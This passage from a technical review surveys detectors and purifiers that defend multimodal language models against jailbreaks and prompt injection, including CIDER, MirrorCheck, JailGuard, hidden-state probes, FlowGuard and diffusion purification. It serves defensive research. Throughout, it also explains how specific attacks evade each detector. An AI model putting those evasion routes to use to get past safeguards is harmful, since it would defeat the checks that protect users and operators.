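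Companies also offer guards as online services. OpenAI's multimodal moderation service dates from September 2024 and runs on a version of GPT-4o, according to *ShieldVLM* (2025). A developer sends it text, with or without an image, and gets back a judgement of the content. *LLaVAShield* (2025) tested it on multi-turn conversations with images. The service found 23.26% of the unsafe cases on the assistant's side, with a precision of 78.95%. A request that builds up over several turns is hard to recognise from any one of them. Like Azure's content detector, the service would probably also miss injected instructions with harmless wording.

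### Checking whether image and words agree

A perturbation creates a mismatch between an image and the model's interpretation of it, and a detector can look for that mismatch without needing a policy.

The simplest version protects an image classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, compare the classifier's label $j$ with CLIP's judgement. They write a short text $P_i$ for every label, such as "Picture of a parrot", and let $h(x,P_i)$ be the cosine similarity between image and text in CLIP's vector space. The rejection score is

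$$R(x)=\left|\max_i h(x,P_i)-h(x,P_j)\right|$$

The score is zero when CLIP's best match is also the classifier's choice, and the system declines to answer if the score is positive. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 70.9% to 63.8% because the two models sometimes disagree about ordinary pictures. An MLLM has no fixed list of answers to compare, so detectors for MLLMs need something else to compare.

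In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 40 harmful queries with five attacked images and five clean ones. They confirmed that an image perturbed for a jailbreak is closer to the harmful query in vector space than a clean image is. But similarity varied so much across queries that no single cut-off separated attacked images from clean ones. Their detector, CIDER, therefore compares each image with a cleaned copy of itself.

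CIDER first encodes the query and the original image as vectors, $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{img}(o)}$, using the encoders of the open model LLaVA. A diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, then cleans the image for up to 350 steps. After every 50 steps CIDER encodes the result as $E_{\text{img}(d)}$ and checks whether

$$\langle E_{\text{text}},E_{\text{img}(o)}\rangle-\langle E_{\text{text}},E_{\text{img}(d)}\rangle>\tau$$

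where the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. Cleaning a normal photograph should barely change its similarity to the query. Cleaning an attacked image removes part of what the attacker added, and the similarity drops. If the drop exceeds $\tau$ at any check, the system refuses the request. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that 95% of clean images passed when paired with harmful queries.

CIDER flagged 79.69% of 800 attacks made with one method and 93.87% of 800 made with another. On the first set, the attack success rate against LLaVA fell from 60% to 0%, so the fifth of attacks that CIDER missed must have failed against LLaVA anyway. Against MiniGPT-4, another open model, the rate fell from 57% to 9%. The check added about one second per input.

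CIDER hurt honest users much more than one would expect from its threshold. Performance on a benchmark of ordinary visual tasks fell by about 30%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to CIDER's blanket refusals. The way they chose the threshold may also have contributed. They used clean images unrelated to the harmful queries, whereas people normally ask about what is in the picture. If someone asks about a bird and the cleaning blurs the bird, the similarity drops even without an attack.

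CIDER is designed only for computed perturbations. Text drawn in an image should survive the cleaning, so CIDER would have little to measure. For attacks that use such text, Xu and colleagues suggest software that reads text in images.

*MirrorCheck* starts from the model's answer. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, ask the defended model $F$ to describe the image $x_{\text{in}}$, and give the description to a text-to-image model $G$, which draws a new picture:

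$$t=F(x_{\text{in}},p),\qquad x_{\text{gen}}=G(t)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt that asks for a description. An image encoder then turns both pictures into vectors, $z_{\text{in}}$ and $z_{\text{gen}}$, and the detector raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below a threshold:

$$\frac{z_{\text{in}}\cdot z_{\text{gen}}}{\|z_{\text{in}}\|\,\|z_{\text{gen}}\|}<\tau$$

If a perturbed picture of a cat makes the model write "a dog on a sofa", the generator draws a dog, and the two pictures don't match. Fares and colleagues compare two images rather than an image and its caption because models that match images to text often ignore word order and position, and would treat a dog chasing a man much like a man chasing a dog. They set the detection threshold $\tau$ at the point on the receiver operating characteristic curve where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most.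 A more elaborate version picks its generator and encoders at random to make the detector harder to attack.

The team tested each attack on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. With the randomised version, accuracy reached 94% to 99% on the captioning model BLIP-2, but only 85% on LLaVA and 67% on MiniGPT-4. The similarity scores explain the difference: in one configuration, clean images scored 0.729 and attacked ones 0.504 on BLIP-2, compared with 0.651 and 0.568 on MiniGPT-4. If a model's descriptions are already loose, or an attack only partly succeeds, the redrawn picture is little help in detecting tampering. In the same comparison, CIDER reached 85% on MiniGPT-4 and between 77% and 87% throughout. Because these attacks mostly aimed to produce wrong descriptions, CIDER apparently depends less on a harmful query than its rationale implies.

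MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image: five to generate an image and ten to compare images. Fares and colleagues say that generating the image in 10 steps instead of 50 cuts the total to 1.2 seconds with little loss of accuracy, though it is unclear how fewer steps would shorten the comparison.

MirrorCheck misses attacks that leave the model's description correct. If a model is asked to describe a picture of a mug with a note reading "teapot", and it answers "a mug with a note that says teapot", the redrawn picture matches the original. A structure-based jailbreak can pass in the same way, because its content is visible in the image and the model describes it accurately. MirrorCheck may also raise false alarms on documents and charts, because an image generator can't redraw something like a tax form from a one-sentence description. The main tests used photographs.

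### Measuring the pixels

Some detectors ignore the input's meaning. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces an image to 51 numbers and trains a small classifier on them. Nine numbers describe how the image divides into coarse and fine detail, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, and two describe edges and texture. The last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. The classifiers have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, far fewer than any guard model has.

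The detector was at least 97.8% accurate on the kind of perturbation it had trained on. On unfamiliar kinds accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. The team also tested it on images perturbed to jailbreak vision-language models, using 500 clean and 500 attacked images at each perturbation budget and holding back a fifth of the data for testing:

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
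| 16/255 | 86.82% | 0.930 |
| 32/255 | 92.41% | 0.958 |
| 64/255 | 94.83% | 0.970 |
| Unconstrained | 98.20% | 0.987 |

Small perturbations are harder to detect because photographs differ so much from one another. A picture of gravel has far more fine detail than a picture of the sky. A large perturbation pushes an image's statistics outside the normal range, but a small one may only make the statistics of the sky picture slightly more like those of the gravel. Yang and colleagues' proof that clean and attacked images are separable covers only one pair of images at a time. For a clean image $x$, its attacked version $x'$ and the 51 numbers $\phi$, they draw the boundary perpendicular to $\phi(x')-\phi(x)$, halfway between the two, which is possible for any two distinct points. A useful detector needs one boundary that works for all images, and only the experiments give evidence about whether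 one exists.

The experiments also don't test the small budgets that matter most. The attack that made Qwen2-VL comply with nearly every harmful request needed only a quarter of the smallest budget in the table. Jailbreakers can normally make larger changes, but a detector like this one gives them a good reason to keep the changes small.

FeatureLens cannot detect structure-based attacks, because a screenshot of a forbidden request has much the same edges and textures as a screenshot of a shopping list. It may also flag harmless images that have been sharpened or heavily compressed, since these edits also change fine detail.

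### Sound and video

For sound and video, guard models have the broadest published tests. Zhu and colleagues criticise two common shortcuts. Moderating only a transcript of speech misses the tone of voice and the background noise. Judging a video frame by frame misses the order of events, and a set of instructions may be harmful only as a sequence. Specialised video models do follow events over time, and one, HolmesVAU, reached an F1 of 95.92% on a benchmark of violent footage. But these models can't apply a written policy, and they mostly recognise physical incidents such as fights and explosions. Footage of a fight isn't in itself an attack on a model.

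Guards detect plainly spoken harmful requests fairly well. The models that Wang and colleagues compared in 2026 had an average recall of 90% on harmful audio without accompanying text, but 60% on AJailBench, which converts written jailbreaks into speech and distorts the timing, pitch or volume. Jiang and colleagues found a similar drop when GuardReasoner-Omni caught 85.93% of direct requests but only 49.95% of a mixed set of optimised text and perturbed speech. The faint signal hidden in a recording of rain would be even harder to catch if the sentence it produces is innocuous.

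These tools remain weakest on video. Zhu and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.18% on video for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B. Wang and colleagues tested the same guard on harmful videos without text, from a benchmark it was not trained on, and it detected 8% of them. OmniGuard-7B detected 26%, and MiMo-V2.5, the best general model in their overall ranking, detected 65%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B also flagged 47% of the harmless video questions in another part of the test, so its misses can't be explained simply by a high threshold for flagging content.

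## Can the model's own behaviour reveal an attack?

External tools check the input or the answer for signs of an attack. The defended model's own behaviour provides further evidence, because a successful attack has to change what the model computes. A detector can query the model several times and compare the answers, or read the numbers the model computes before it answers. Repeated queries take more computation, while reading internal numbers requires more access to the model.

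### Comparing answers to altered copies

JailGuard, built by Zhang and colleagues, detects attacks using only the model's answers. It assumes that attacks are more fragile than harmless inputs. An attacker tunes an image or a prompt until it works, so a small change may break it, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after some blurring.

JailGuard makes $N$ altered copies of the input and collects the model's responses, $R_1,\dots,R_N$. If the input is an image, it randomly chooses to blur each copy (with a probability of 45%), rotate it (34%) or reduce its number of colours (21%). It then represents each response by the average of its word vectors and records the cosine similarity of every pair of responses in a matrix $S$.

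Row $i$ of this matrix shows how similar response $i$ is to each response, including itself. Dividing the row by its sum gives numbers that add up to 1, so JailGuard can treat them as a probability distribution $Q_i$. It compares each pair of distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{i,j}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

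JailGuard flags the input if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, which is 0.025 for images. It also flags the input if every response contains a refusal phrase, since matching refusals would show almost no divergence.

Suppose a diner asks for a summary of the menu whose small print promotes the soup, and three altered copies produce these invented responses: "Order the soup", "I recommend the soup" and "The menu offers pasta, fish and two salads". Let the first two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the third. Then

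$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.3\\0.9&1&0.3\\0.3&0.3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.455&0.409&0.136\\0.409&0.455&0.136\\0.188&0.188&0.625\end{pmatrix}$$

The two soup answers barely diverge ($D_{1,2}=0.005$), but $D_{1,3}$ is 0.51 and $D_{3,1}$ is 0.64. One copy in which the injection fails is therefore enough for JailGuard to flag the menu. If each pair of answers had a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence would be 0.004 and the menu would pass.

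Whether JailGuard detects the attack depends heavily on how the answers are worded. If the third answer had a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the largest divergence would be only 0.019, and JailGuard would miss the attack. This could easily happen with short answers such as "The sign says stop" and "The sign says go", which share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 items covering 15 types of attack. Only 1,000 of the items include images: 200 perturbed images, 200 images containing text and 600 harmless ones. The image tests used MiniGPT-4, an early open model, so the results are mostly of historical interest. With eight copies per input, JailGuard classified 82.90% of the image items correctly and caught 88.25% of the attacks. The best alternative they tried, which asks the multimodal model whether the input is harmful, classified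 70.70% correctly and caught 34% of the attacks.

The reported precision of 74% implies that JailGuard also flagged 124 of the 600 harmless images, or about 21%. The rate may be higher on new data, because the team chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the same data.

Increasing the number of copies from 2 to 32 raised the share of image attacks caught from 60% to 100%. But overall accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 copies, because each extra copy gives a harmless input another chance to produce one odd answer.

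### When an attack is not fragile

The premise that attacks are fragile fails if an attack survives the alterations. A forbidden request in large letters stays legible after moderate blurring or cropping of the margin. If the model complies with the request in every copy, its answers agree and JailGuard detects no attack. Structure-based attacks such as this one are therefore a harder test of the premise than faint perturbations.

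Harmless inputs can also be fragile. Blurring may make the small type on a medicine label unreadable, and rotating a photograph changes the correct answer to "Which way does the arrow point?" Answers to open-ended requests vary even when the input is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues mention a request to suggest names for a group chat, which produces different names every time.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retested JailGuard on three newer models with six jailbreaks. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and JailGuard averaged 0.48 on both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.59 on CogVLM. On MML, a jailbreak that encodes the request and has the model reconstruct it, JailGuard scored between 0.23 and 0.40 because harmless inputs produced more varied answers than the attacks did.

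JailGuard should have been better at detecting the two perturbation-based attacks, and on CogVLM it was, scoring 0.80 and 0.70. But on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL it scored below 0.5 for both attacks, so fragility is not a reliable sign of a perturbation either.

This test was harder than the original in two ways. The harmless inputs came from a benchmark of demanding tasks, such as writing code to reproduce a figure, for which answers naturally vary. Also, Zhang and colleagues had kept only attacks that worked, whereas Liang and colleagues applied each attack method to a set of harmful requests, so some of the attacks may have failed on every copy. JailGuard's average score on LLaVA over five of the attacks also fell between versions of the study, from 0.73 in the earlier *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) to 0.48 in the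 revised version.

JailGuard took 15 to 21 seconds per input in the retest. Running the copies as one batch would cut the delay but use more memory. Zhang and colleagues estimated that eight copies add about 25% to MiniGPT-4's memory use.

### Reading the hidden states

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last token's hidden state can carry information from all the tokens before it, including those from the image, so detectors often use it as a summary of the whole input.

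A probe is a small classifier that developers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For the hidden state $e^l$ at layer $l$, a linear probe computes

$$C_l(e^l)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot e^l+b))}$$

Developers choose the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the result is close to 1 for inputs labelled unsafe and close to 0 for those labelled safe. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far an input lies along it. Changing the hidden states along such a direction, rather than only measuring them as a probe does, would steer the model's answer, which is a form of mitigation.

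Reading hidden states takes one pass through the model and no generated text, so a probe can flag an attack before the model starts its answer. The probe needs access to the model's internals, though. Companies that run an open model or develop their own have this access, but customers of a commercial service usually don't.

Liang and colleagues fitted one linear probe per layer, using 100 safe and 100 unsafe examples, none of them jailbreaks. They kept the layers where the probe was at least 90% accurate on validation data. For each input, these probes give a short list of probabilities that it is unsafe. Jailbroken requests scored lower than plain harmful ones but, on average, higher than safe ones. An attack that gets the model to comply can evidently still leave traces in the layers before the output.

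However, the scores of safe and attacked inputs overlapped too much at any single layer for a simple cut-off to separate them. The team therefore trained an autoencoder on the probe outputs for 320 safe inputs. This small network compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well but unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a suspected attack.

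They compared this detector, Learning to Detect (LoD), with two others that use the model's internals. HiddenDetect checks hidden states for signs associated with refusal words. GradSafe compares the gradient a prompt produces with those of known unsafe prompts, using gradients with respect to the model's parameters rather than the pixels. The table gives AUROC on LLaVA, except in the last column, which shows the share of attacks LoD caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

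| Attack | JailGuard | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | LoD | LoD, caught at 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FC-Attack (request in a flowchart) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 48% |
| JOOD (input in an unfamiliar form) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 44% |
| HADES (constructed and perturbed image) | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.99 | >0.99 | 98% |
| MML (encoded request) | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0% |
| VAJM (perturbed image) | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.97 | >0.99 | 80% |
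| UMK (perturbed image and optimised text) | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 22% |

LoD is the only one of the four methods that never scored very low, and it took between 0.25 and 0.62 seconds per input across the three models. GradSafe was nearly perfect on MML, but on UMK it nearly always rated harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

The last column is less encouraging. LoD had an AUROC of 0.96 on MML, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught none of those attacks on any of the three models. A few harmless inputs scored higher than every MML attack, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those inputs missed all the attacks. The test had at most a few hundred harmless inputs, so a handful of them determine this figure. Still, a busy service that can tolerate few false alarms cannot rely on LoD to catch encoded requests.

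LoD's probes learned to separate harmful topics from harmless ones, and all six attacks in the test were jailbreaks. LoD is therefore closer to a guard model that uses the model's internal activations than to a detector of tampering. The experiment gives no evidence that it would detect a perturbed road sign or an instruction to recommend the soup.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) did include prompt injections. Its detector stores the hidden states of about 65,000 labelled examples. For a new input, it finds the nearest stored examples at each layer, computes the share that are malicious and averages that share over a range of layers. On images given to the open model Phi-3.5, it reached an F1 of 0.99 with no false alarms. However, the harmless images came from visual question-answering benchmarks, while many of the malicious ones were text rendered as an image, so the detector may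 have separated them partly by format.

*SALLIE* also measures how well such a detector transfers to another model. It applies its settings to Gemma-4-E2B, which was not used to choose them, and stores a new set of hidden states. Adjusting only the threshold raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98 on images and from 0.62 to 0.79 on text. The hidden states contained the information needed to detect attacks, but the old threshold was wrong for the new model.

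### Comparing predictions with and without the image

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowGuard, which needs less access to the model than a probe does. It uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. FlowGuard counts as a detector here because, when it flags an input, the system suppresses the answer instead of repairing it.

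The detector runs the model three times: on the text alone, on the image with the neutral prompt "Describe this image", and on both together. Call the resulting distributions over the first token $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$. FlowGuard computes four numbers from them:

$$U_v=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_t),\qquad U_t=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_v)$$

$$R=1-\text{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,P_v),\qquad S=\frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_{mm})$$

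$U_v$ measures how much the prediction changes when the image is added to the text, and $U_t$ how much it changes when the user's text replaces the neutral prompt. $R$ measures the agreement between text and image, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. $S$ uses the entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty. If the text alone leaves 3 bits of uncertainty, the image alone 2 bits and the two together 1 bit, then $S=1.5$. Yeon and colleagues expect harmless pairs to have a positive $S$, because a picture and a question normally clarify each other. Under attack, the combination may leave the model less certain, making $S$ negative.

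They trained an isolation forest, which needs no examples of attacks, on these four numbers from 10,000 harmless pairs. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

On LLaVA-1.5, FlowGuard's average AUROC was 0.942. It ranged from 0.90 for a text attack that fills the prompt with fake dialogue to 0.97 for plain harmful requests. For one set of harmful requests, FlowGuard cut the success rate of FigStep, which draws the request as text in an image, from 84.0% to 7.2%. It cut UMK's success rate from 96.0% to 8.7%. The false positive rate was 2.4%, and the three passes took about 1.3 seconds. FlowGuard also worked on GPT-4.1-mini through its commercial interface, which returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens. The average attack success rate there was 10.4%.

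These results are strong for a detector that uses four numbers and no attack data, but it learned normal behaviour from short questions about everyday photographs. A request to turn a chart into code may produce quite different first-token probabilities. Yeon and colleagues partly addressed this by testing blurry photographs taken by blind users and harmless questions with alarming wording. With FlowGuard in place, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8% on the photographs and from 82.1% to 79.5% on the questions. An operator with unusual traffic could retrain the forest, since about 2,000 harmless examples were enough to train it.

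Training the detector on attacks from one benchmark made it worse at detecting attacks from other benchmarks. A classifier trained this way had an AUROC of 0.982 on its own benchmark but 0.612 and 0.558 on two others. The forest it replaced scored between 0.878 and 0.915 on all three.

### Do probes recognise harm or phrasing?

Probes often score highly. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, reports consistently high F1 for a lightweight classifier trained on the internal states of eight language models. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such scores can be misleading. They tested only text prompts, on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

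They first trained probes on one harmless and one malicious dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. On malicious prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes caught between 0% and 43%, and larger models did no better than small ones.

A much simpler classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100% on the original datasets. A classifier can therefore pass the usual test without representing harm at all, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording.

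In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Depending on the model and dataset, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts so that they no longer sounded like the malicious set, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

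The bread prompts are the strongest evidence that the probes had learned phrasing. The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence, since these probes tended to pass unfamiliar prompts of any kind, including malicious ones. Three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe, so the information was available but the probes had failed to extract it.

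Part of the collapse on new datasets may come from the threshold. If all the prompts in a new dataset score lower than the training prompts, a probe can label every one harmless and still rank the malicious prompts above the harmless ones. Unlike accuracy at a fixed threshold, AUROC measures this ranking. The recalibration results in *SALLIE* fit this explanation.

So do the results of David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, who also tested only text prompts. They used 13 benchmarks, leaving each out of training in turn and testing on it. On HarmBench, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of about 0.81, far above guessing, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught at most 29% of HarmBench prompts. The comparison is imperfect because David and Fomin also trained on many more datasets.

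The main experiment added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model answers. On average, this raised AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Using the meaningless labels A and B instead worked about as well.

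David and Fomin see the result with A and B as answering the complaint about trigger words, since the gain does not depend on naming an attack. It answers the complaint only in part, because the users' prompts still contain alarming words even though the instruction does not, and the probe may still respond to those words. David and Fomin claim only that their probe's ranking transfers better, not that the probe recognises harm.

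It is less clear whether detectors for images and text share this weakness. In two tests of LoD by Liang and colleagues, training the probes on a different set of harmful requests changed the average AUROC by less than 0.015, and harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics scored well below the attacks' averages. Neither test included an equivalent of the bread prompts, such as an FC-Attack-style flowchart that explains how to bake a loaf.

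## How do tools remove an attack from an image?

Like most mitigations, a purifier processes every input, so it does not depend on whether a probe has learned to recognise harm or only phrasing. However, harmless images may lose detail as a result.

### Burying a perturbation in noise

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure as a defence for image classifiers, and most later purifiers follow its design. Like CIDER, DiffPure uses a diffusion model as its denoiser.

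DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$:

$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;n$$

Here $n$ is random noise, drawn separately for each colour value, and $t$ is the diffusion time, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost all noise). As $t$ grows, $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the picture fades while the noise strengthens. The diffusion model then works backwards from $t$ to 0, removing a little noise at each step, and the defended model receives the result.

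*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu et al., 2025) gives DiffPure's tuned setting for small perturbations as $t=0.075$. With the paper's noise schedule, the noisy image is then about $0.97\,x_{\text{adv}}+0.25\,n$. This noise is several times stronger than a perturbation of 4/255, so little remains of the exact pattern the attacker computed. The outline of a cat survives because it extends over thousands of pixels. When the diffusion model removes the noise, it also tends to pull the image towards the clean photographs it learned from (*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, 2022).

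The same paper describes the trade-off in choosing $t$. Too much noise destroys content that the diffusion model can't recover, and too little leaves the perturbation partly intact. Fu and colleagues measured both effects on image captions written by LLaVA-1.5, comparing DiffPure with their own purifier, DiffCAP. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and is unrelated to the detector CIDER. With a short diffusion time of 0.020, DiffPure scored 5.2 points below DiffCAP at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 18.2 points below it at 8/255, where the attack was also adapted to the defence. The short time left too much of the stronger perturbation in the image. With a diffusion time of 0.075, the gap was between 11 and 12 points at every budget, because the added noise damaged the picture even when the perturbation was weak.

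### Choosing the amount of noise for each image

DiffCAP adds noise to the image in steps of 0.01. After each step, a CLIP encoder turns the noisy image into a vector, and DiffCAP compares this with the vector from the previous step. Once their cosine similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$, DiffCAP stops adding noise and runs the diffusion model in reverse. The first few steps should change the encoder's output a lot if they are breaking up a perturbation, and later steps should change it less.

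To set $\tau$, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. They then set $\tau$ to the clean group's average score, about 0.96. The same procedure gave 0.95 for a set of colour photographs and 0.97 for a set of black-and-white sketches, so the threshold seems to need little adjustment for new kinds of image.

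The team tested DiffCAP on 500 images per dataset, with attackers who had the model's gradients but didn't know about the purifier. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5:

| Defence | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, 4/255 (CIDEr) | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3% | 66.0% |
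| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3% | 68.5% |

Both purifiers recover nearly all of the lost performance, and DiffCAP does less damage. DiffCAP is also faster, at about 1.1 seconds per image versus 2.3 for DiffPure, because it usually adds less noise and so has less to remove. The higher caption score on clean images is probably due to chance in sampling, since DiffCAP lowered the score from 125.9 to 122.2 in a separate run on 100 images.

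DiffCAP also remained effective at an attack budget of 16/255, with a caption score of 109.7 against 1.5 for the undefended model. But for budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues imposed a minimum diffusion time of 0.04, so the stopping rule alone did not determine the amount of noise. An operator, who doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance, could safely apply the minimum to every image, but this would remove more detail.

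A more basic limit is that even when a purifier returns a model to roughly its normal behaviour, that behaviour may be unsafe. In a small jailbreak test with 40 harmful prompts, MiniGPT-4 broke its policy on 16 with clean images, 24 with attacked images and 14 after purification.

### Using the model's attention, or training on attacks

Diffusion models are slow and work best on the kind of image they were trained on. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for multimodal models that doesn't use one. F3 instead uses the defended model's attention weights, which determine how much each visual token contributes to the first word of the answer. An attack distorts these weights. The team found that adding random noise to an attacked image moves the weights part of the way back towards those of the clean image, though the answer usually stays wrong.

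F3 uses the noisy copy only as a guide. Let $A(x')$ be the attention weights for the attacked image $x'$ and $A(x^R)$ those for its noisy copy. F3 computes the gradient

$$g=\nabla_{x'}\,\|A(x')-A(x^R)\|_2$$

and moves each pixel in the direction that reduces the difference, with larger changes where the gradient is larger. The changes can reach 32/255, so the "purified" image often looks noisier than the attacked one.

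On 1,000 questions about photographs, the attack lowered InstructBLIP's score from 75.95 to 24.88, and F3 raised it to 54.74. Random noise of the same maximum size raised it only to 31.34, so the direction of F3's changes matters. It is less certain that F3 works by restoring the model's attention to what it would be on the clean image. A simpler version of F3 scored 45.89 when it used the clean image's attention as the target and 46.15 when it used the noisy copy's. If restoring the clean attention were all that mattered, the clean image's attention should have been the better target.

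In the same comparison, F3 made inference about four times slower and DiffPure about 50 times slower. DiffPure recovered more of the score, 61.64 compared with 52.52 for F3. F3 also lowered the score on clean images from 75.95 to 63.26, and it needs gradients from the defended model, so customers of a closed commercial service can't use it.

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and trains a diffusion model specifically on attacks. It fine-tunes InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions, on pairs of attacked and clean images with an instruction to remove adversarial noise and keep the original details. A separate language model then writes a short protective text to put before the user's question.

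CoDefend's purifier alone harmed clean images less than DiffPure did. On LLaVA-1.5, the similarity between captions and images fell from 95.13 to 90.96 with CoDefend's purifier and to 79.48 with DiffPure. Both reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero in every test. However, a model can avoid the attacker's chosen output and still answer incorrectly. When the team trained the purifier on one attack and tested it on another, the second attack's success rate against BLIP-2 fell from 95% to 0%, but accuracy on questions about the images rose only from 37.09% to 39.07%. Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy on the clean versions of these images, so it is unclear how much of the damage remained.

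The evidence for the protective text is weak. In one test it raised accuracy from 62.50% to 65.63%, which is consistent with one more correct answer out of 32. The text lowered the question-answering accuracy of BLIP, an older model, in all three tests with attacks that the purifier had not been trained on, once from 88.98% to 82.68%.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Smoothing an image classifier follows the same idea as *SmoothLLM*, with noisy copies of an image in place of altered prompts. For a classifier $f$, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines the smoothed classifier as

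$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label across noisy copies and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The label then cannot change under any perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The length $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$.

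Intuitively, if the perturbation is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the attacked image overlap heavily, so a label that is clearly the most common prediction on one set must also be the most common on the other. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found the perturbation, so it also covers an attacker who knows the defence. Testing a purifier only against particular attacks cannot provide this guarantee.

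The guarantee covers only small changes, though. If colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.32. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attack that changes every one of them by 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, or 19 times the certified radius. The certificate covers an equal change to every value only up to about 0.2/255. It also doesn't cover stickers of any useful size, since adding a white square of 10 × 10 pixels to a black background is a change of length 17. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

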